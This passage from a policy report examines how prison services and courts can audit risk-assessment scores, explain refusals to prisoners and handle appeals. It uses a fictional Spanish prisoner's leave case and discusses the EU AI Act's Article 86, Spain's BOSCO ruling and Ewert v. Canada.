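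A service can require that every override cite a fact in the file and explain why the tool missed it or gave it too little weight. "He seemed evasive" would not qualify. The service should also count overrides by sex, age and origin, separating those that raise the risk rating from those that lower it. If officers lower the rating for 10% of one group and 3% of another with similar files, someone needs to read those files. Someone also needs to read the files of officers who hardly ever override, because they may be leaving biased scores in place.

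### Blind double review

Counting overrides can show that they are uneven, but not whether they are right. To find that out, a second person has to decide some of the same cases without knowing what the tool produced or what the first official decided. The reviewer also shouldn't know what happened afterwards, because a release is easy to call wrong once the person has reoffended.

For the 1,000 missed appointments, the service could review all 30 overrides and a random 200 of the 970 results that officers accepted. Reviewers would expect to find 16 or 17 errors among the 200, though the number could range from about 10 to 23 by chance. Scaled up to all 970, that range gives an estimate of between 50 and 110 errors that officers accepted. The estimate is rough but much more useful than the 3% override rate. At half an hour per case, the review would take 115 hours, or about three weeks of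 one person's time.

The review also gives the service a comparison similar to the one in Wisconsin. If blind reviewers agree with the tool in 70% of cases and officers who saw its output agree in 90%, the tool is probably changing about a fifth of the decisions. The service can then read the cases where reviewers and officers differ to find out whether the tool helped.

Reviewers can be wrong too, and a decision on leave may have no single right answer. The service should give perhaps 50 of the files to two blind reviewers. If the two disagree in 15% of cases, a 15% disagreement with the original officer is not unusual. A third person can settle the cases that matter most. If someone is in prison because of what looks like a mistake, the service has to reopen the case as well as record the problem.

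Checking risk ratings takes longer because a service can judge their accuracy only from later reoffending. It can compare how well the tool's original categories and the officers' adjusted ones predicted reoffending. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) made this kind of comparison using the records of 40,539 people assessed in Ontario.

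Courts need a different arrangement, since a prison service can't assess a judge's decisions without threatening the judge's independence. Judges could organise the review themselves, using anonymised files from closed cases. It would take them a few days a year, and they might learn how often they would have decided differently without the score on the last page.

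## Telling the person concerned and handling a challenge

The person concerned can often spot a wrong decision the same day, because he knows whether he was in a fight or came back late from leave, while a blind review may find it months after everyone has acted on it. This only works if he can see what the file and the tool contain about him, and if someone can change the decision.

### What a refusal should tell the prisoner

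Tomás, a fictional prisoner in Spain, asks for four days' leave to visit his daughter. The prison's treatment board refuses, and the notice reads "High risk. Misconduct." He can't challenge the decision because he doesn't know what the risk is or which misconduct the board means. A useful notice would look more like the one below, which uses an invented score.

| What Tomás needs | What the notice contains |
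|---|---|
| To know that the board used a tool | The tool's name and version, and the date of the score |
| The inputs about him | Every answer, with its source, including "serious disciplinary offence, June 2025" |
| The meaning of the output | "45%, high: the estimated chance that someone with these answers won't return from leave" |
| The known error rate | How many people with a high score returned on time, and the date of the last test |
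| The board's own reasons | Facts that would support the refusal without the score |
| A body that can change the result | The judge's address, the deadline and how to get a free lawyer |

A notice to the person concerned can easily leave out what the output means. The Conversation explains that in England and Wales, the OASys assessment can rate the same person high for general reoffending, medium for violence and low for sexual offences. If the notice contains only the word "high", it could refer to any of these three risks.

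Services will be most reluctant to disclose the error rate. Based on the audit of RisCanvi, a Catalan service that refuses leave because of a high risk of breaking the sentence would have to tell the person that more than 99% of people with that rating don't break it. If a service would be embarrassed to disclose this, it shouldn't refuse leave because of the rating.

### One wrong entry, from request to appeal

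Tomás asks for the inputs and for the reports the board read. A week later he gets them, with another prisoner's name blacked out. The June 2025 offence is a fight. The prison punished him for it, but a judge annulled the punishment in September because the witness had named the wrong man, and nobody updated the database.

He sends the prison a copy of the judge's order. A registry officer compares it with the court's own copy, removes the entry and records why. If she couldn't settle the question quickly, she could mark the entry as disputed and calculate the score with and without it, so that the board would know how much it affected the result.

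The recalculated score is 30%. That is "normal" in Spain's real leave table, where normal runs from 20% to 35% and high starts at 40%.

Many services would now write to Tomás that they have corrected his record and that he can apply again. But the refusal stands, and he is still in prison on the weekend he asked for. The psychologist's report, which the board also read, still describes him as "quick to anger, as in June". The word "misconduct" in the notice came from the same entry, though it looked like a separate reason given by a person. Spanish prisoners need a record free of misconduct to qualify for leave, so the entry would have counted against him even without a score.

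In Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025), lawyer Daniel Amelang says he sees this double counting in real rulings. A court may list a breach of temporary leave, drug use and a high risk score as three reasons, when the prisoner breached his leave by using drugs and the score is high for the same reason.

The refusal can also hurt Tomás's next application, because one of the ten factors in the Spanish table is whether the prisoner has been on leave before. A prisoner refused leave because of a false entry therefore starts his next application with a worse score than if he had gone on leave and come back.

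So the board has to decide again, with a corrected psychologist's report and preferably with members who did not vote the first time. It should do so before the date of the visit. It may still refuse, for instance because the daughter's mother has withdrawn her offer to host him, but then Tomás has a true reason that he can answer or act on. If he disagrees, he can complain to the prison supervision judge and then appeal to the provincial court. A data-protection office can't replace the judge or the court, because it can have the entry corrected but can't grant him leave.

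The prison should also trace any other decision that relied on the fight, such as a refused move to a more open regime, and reopen it. It should search the database for other punishments that judges have annulled, since Tomás is unlikely to be the only prisoner affected.

### What prisoners in Spain get to see

Real prisoners are told much less than Tomás. Borja, a former inmate of Valdemoro prison near Madrid, told Civio that his refusals listed several reasons and then TVR, the table's Spanish initials, with a small number and no explanation. According to Amelang, prisoners complain to the first judge without having seen the board's report, which their lawyers receive only on appeal to the provincial court. Fanega, Fresneda Portillo and Beltrán Camacho (2024) write in *Publicación del algoritmo penitenciario TVR* that notices don't include the score, only reasons chosen from a standard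 list of 67. Practice may differ between prisons, but neither kind of notice lets a prisoner check the score.

The provincial courts pay attention to the score. Civio found 250 of their published rulings from 2024 that mention the table, and 206 relied on its result. At least 37 used it to overrule the board, in one direction or the other. The prison administration describes the table as just another tool and the board's study as decisive, which is hard to reconcile with those 37 cases. The count covers only published rulings that mention the table, so it doesn't show how often the score matters in leave cases overall.

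Spain's constitutional court has considered a prisoner's access to the reports behind refusals of leave. In March 2019 Hassan Ashini, a prisoner in Tenerife, asked for the educator's, psychologist's and social worker's reports on him so that he could contest his refusals. The director said no, and two courts agreed with her, citing confidentiality, the safety of the staff who write reports and the relationship between staff and prisoners. They added that he would see the reports once he went to court.

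The Tribunal Constitucional's *Sentencia 164/2021* (2021) rejected that last argument, because a right to see documents held by the administration is of little use if the person has to sue first. It accepted that safety or treatment can justify withholding a report, but only when the reasons are found in the law and relate to the particular prisoner. Because prisoners depend on the prison for their documents, courts must also read the exceptions narrowly.

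Ashini won his case after two and a half years but still did not have the reports. The court sent the case back for a new ruling on whether there was a valid reason to withhold them. It also noted that he had not relied on his separate right to see his personal data, so a prisoner in his position would do well to invoke both rights. In 2025, lawyers were still telling Civio that they got access late, which suggests the judgment has not changed practice much.

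Appealing also costs money. The Tribunal Constitucional's *Sentencia 119/2019* (2019) found that a court in Lleida had violated a prisoner's rights by denying him free legal help to appeal against a refusal of leave. Such help matters even more when a score is involved, since few prisoners can challenge a statistical formula on their own.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. It covers decisions an organisation bases on output from nearly any high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

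The article fits Tomás's refusal fairly well if his score comes from a high-risk AI system, because the prison both used the tool and took the decision. It would fit less well if the prison had passed the score to a judge who then refused the leave. The article gives a right against the organisation that both uses the tool and takes the decision, and it isn't clear what happens when these are different bodies. This is a serious gap in sentence execution, because one body often prepares a decision that another takes.

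Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc takes this to refer mainly to the GDPR, which entitles people to information about the logic of automated decisions. But prisons generally fall under the law-enforcement directive instead, and its right of access doesn't mention that logic. Article 86 may therefore help prisoners more than people refused a loan, though national law can restrict the right it gives.

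The start date of the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act is uncertain. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 but didn't change the wording of Article 86, which is in a different chapter. On one reading the right therefore already exists, but on another it can't work until December 2027 because it depends on a classification of high-risk systems that doesn't apply until then. A service can avoid this question by giving explanations now.

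Even in full force, the article would give Tomás only part of what he needs. An explanation might show that the score relied on a fight in June, but the article doesn't oblige anyone to correct the entry, publish an error rate or reconsider the decision.

### The Spanish ruling on source code

Spain's supreme court has gone beyond requiring explanations, in a case about BOSCO, a government program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. An energy company enters the applicant's details, and the program returns a yes or a no without reasons. Civio, a foundation that monitors public bodies, asked for the source code to check whether the program applied the law correctly. The transparency council granted it the technical specification and test results but not the code, and two courts upheld the refusal.

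The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) ordered the government to hand over BOSCO's code, nearly seven years after Civio had complained to the council. The judges accepted that the state owned the copyright and that publishing code can help attackers. But the state could not rely on those dangers in general terms and had to show the actual harm and weigh it against the public interest. The judges reasoned that outside scrutiny can also make software safer, and Spain had published the code of its own COVID tracing app. A description of how BOSCO was supposed to work could not prove that it followed the law, and an error in an automatic program repeats in every similar case.

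This ruling was not about prison tools, but the law professor Miquel Julià-Pijoan argues in infoLibre that the secrecy around RisCanvi conflicts with it. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos (2026)* goes further and argues that public algorithms need the same transparency as regulations because they also settle decisions in advance.

A prison service would have two decent replies. First, the court was considering a program that decides by itself whether someone gets a social benefit, while a board or judge decides on prison leave. Second, the court wrote only that access to code may *sometimes* be necessary, and public security is one of the legal grounds for refusing it. Still, a few days outside prison matter at least as much as a discount on electricity, and a score given as a bare number is no better explained than BOSCO's yes or no. The ruling gives prisoners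 a strong argument, but they could still lose.

Source code would also help someone challenging a risk score less than it helped Civio. BOSCO applies written rules, so a programmer can compare its code with the law. Reading a risk score's code can reveal faults like OxRec's, but it can't show whether the score predicts anything.

### Who has to prove that a tool works

Canada's supreme court put that burden on the prison service in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five psychological and risk assessment tools, including Static-99, the predecessor of one of the Dutch tools for sexual offences. He argued that nobody had shown they were accurate for Indigenous prisoners. Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is accurate, up to date and complete.

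The majority held that this duty covers the results of such tools. The service had known about the concern since 2000 but kept using the tools without the research needed to settle it, so it had broken the law.

The court did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. He won a declaration that the service had breached its duty, but not his release or a ban on the tools. The reasoning is still valuable because a prisoner can't run a validation study. If he had to prove the bias himself, a service would be safer from a challenge if it did less research.

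The case doesn't bind European courts, but some prisoners in Europe could make the same argument. The researchers who designed the Spanish leave table studied nearly 1,500 people, including only 62 women and 83 foreigners from outside the EU with no ties to Spain. Yet prisons use the table on women, and it rates every foreigner in that position as maximum risk, even one with the lowest possible score on everything else. A woman or a foreigner refused leave could reasonably ask the prison for evidence that the score works for people like them.

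*State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin sentencing case, shows a weaker approach. Eric Loomis objected that the company behind a risk tool called COMPAS kept its method secret. The state's supreme court let judges keep considering the score, provided it didn't determine the sentence and the report included written warnings about the tool's limits. Unlike Borja, Loomis could check the answers about himself. But with only a warning, the judge has to guess how unreliable the score is, and nobody is required to find out.

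### Disputes over access to the tools

People knew the ten factors in the Spanish leave table, but no law or published instruction gave their weights. Fanega and colleagues found most of the formula in an unpublished, undated report held by a few university libraries, and published it in 2024, some thirty years after prisons began to use the table. They then calculated all 6,144 possible results. Only nine fell into the low or very low categories, and 99.3% were high or worse. Like the Dutch 21%, this is a share of possible combinations of answers, not of people, but it suggests that a low rating is almost impossible to get.

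Civio asked the interior ministry how often boards granted leave at each level of risk, and how often nationality alone had produced a high score. The ministry answered that it could not extract statistics from the table. After a complaint, it supplied the number of leaves granted to Spaniards and to foreigners, which doesn't answer either question. If the ministry's explanation is true, the ministry can't check its own tool either, which is worse than refusing to release the figures.

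Outsiders have had more access to RisCanvi than its critics sometimes suggest. Julià-Pijoan writes that they have seen only the list of variables, but El País (2021) reported that Carlos Castillo, a researcher at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, had access to the algorithm itself. He concluded that it was neither drastically better nor drastically worse than similar systems abroad. Dribia's auditors also had data from the prison service. But a prisoner still can't learn from any of this how much his lack of family support added to his rating. infoLibre reports no official reason why researchers got access that the defence didn't.

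Some information about how OASys works is public, but according to The Conversation, scientists outside the government had still not been allowed to test it on the underlying records by 2023, more than two decades after its introduction. The Ministry of Justice cited data protection, because a test would require personal data, including race and gender.

That reason has some merit, because these records are among the most sensitive a state holds. But anyone checking whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently needs to know people's ethnicity. Researchers in Sweden and Catalonia have studied thousands of released prisoners without publishing anyone's details, and the more recent plan to test OxRec on a national sample suggests that England and Wales can do the same. The Council of Europe wants services to publish anonymised data from such research. People in small groups may be recognisable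 even without names, so it is often better to have approved researchers work on the records in a secure facility.

### When secrecy is justified

Tomás's file may contain private information about other people, such as a victim's address or the name of a prisoner who informed on him. The prison should black this out, but privacy is a poor reason to keep Tomás's own data from him.

Staff safety is also a concern, since a prisoner may blame the psychologist whose report kept him in prison. The prison could remove the author's name or have a senior colleague present the report. If it wants to withhold a whole passage, it should explain why this particular prisoner is dangerous to the author, as the constitutional court required in Ashini's case.

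Services also worry that prisoners will game a tool if they know how it works. Prisoners can't change most of the strongest factors, such as age at first conviction, because these are in the past. If publishing the factors leads a prisoner to finish drug treatment to lower his score, that is a benefit. The worry is more reasonable for interviews, where someone who knows the scoring could rehearse the right answers. A service could keep the detailed interview guide confidential and still publish the factors, their weights and the error rates. OxRec's formula was public the whole time Dutch officers used it.

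When something must stay secret, an independent auditor can still test it by examining the code, as the Dutch inspectors did, and the results for thousands of people. This protects everyone the tool is used on, but the auditor won't discover that Tomás's fight never happened, because the tool processed the false entry correctly.

The prison could show the withheld material only to Tomás's lawyer, who could then challenge the method or hire an expert but couldn't ask Tomás whether an allegation is true. Tomás therefore needs at least a summary specific enough to answer. He can't answer "the prison has information about violence", but if he is told "the prison has recorded that you hit a man in the dining hall in June 2025", he can send the judge's order.

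For scores, the prison has an easier option that services seem to have overlooked. It can let the lawyer ask for the same calculation with one or two inputs changed. Tomás's lawyer would learn that the score falls from 45% to 30% without the fight, which is what he needs for the appeal. A few such requests reveal little about the rest of the formula, and each should take an officer a couple of minutes.
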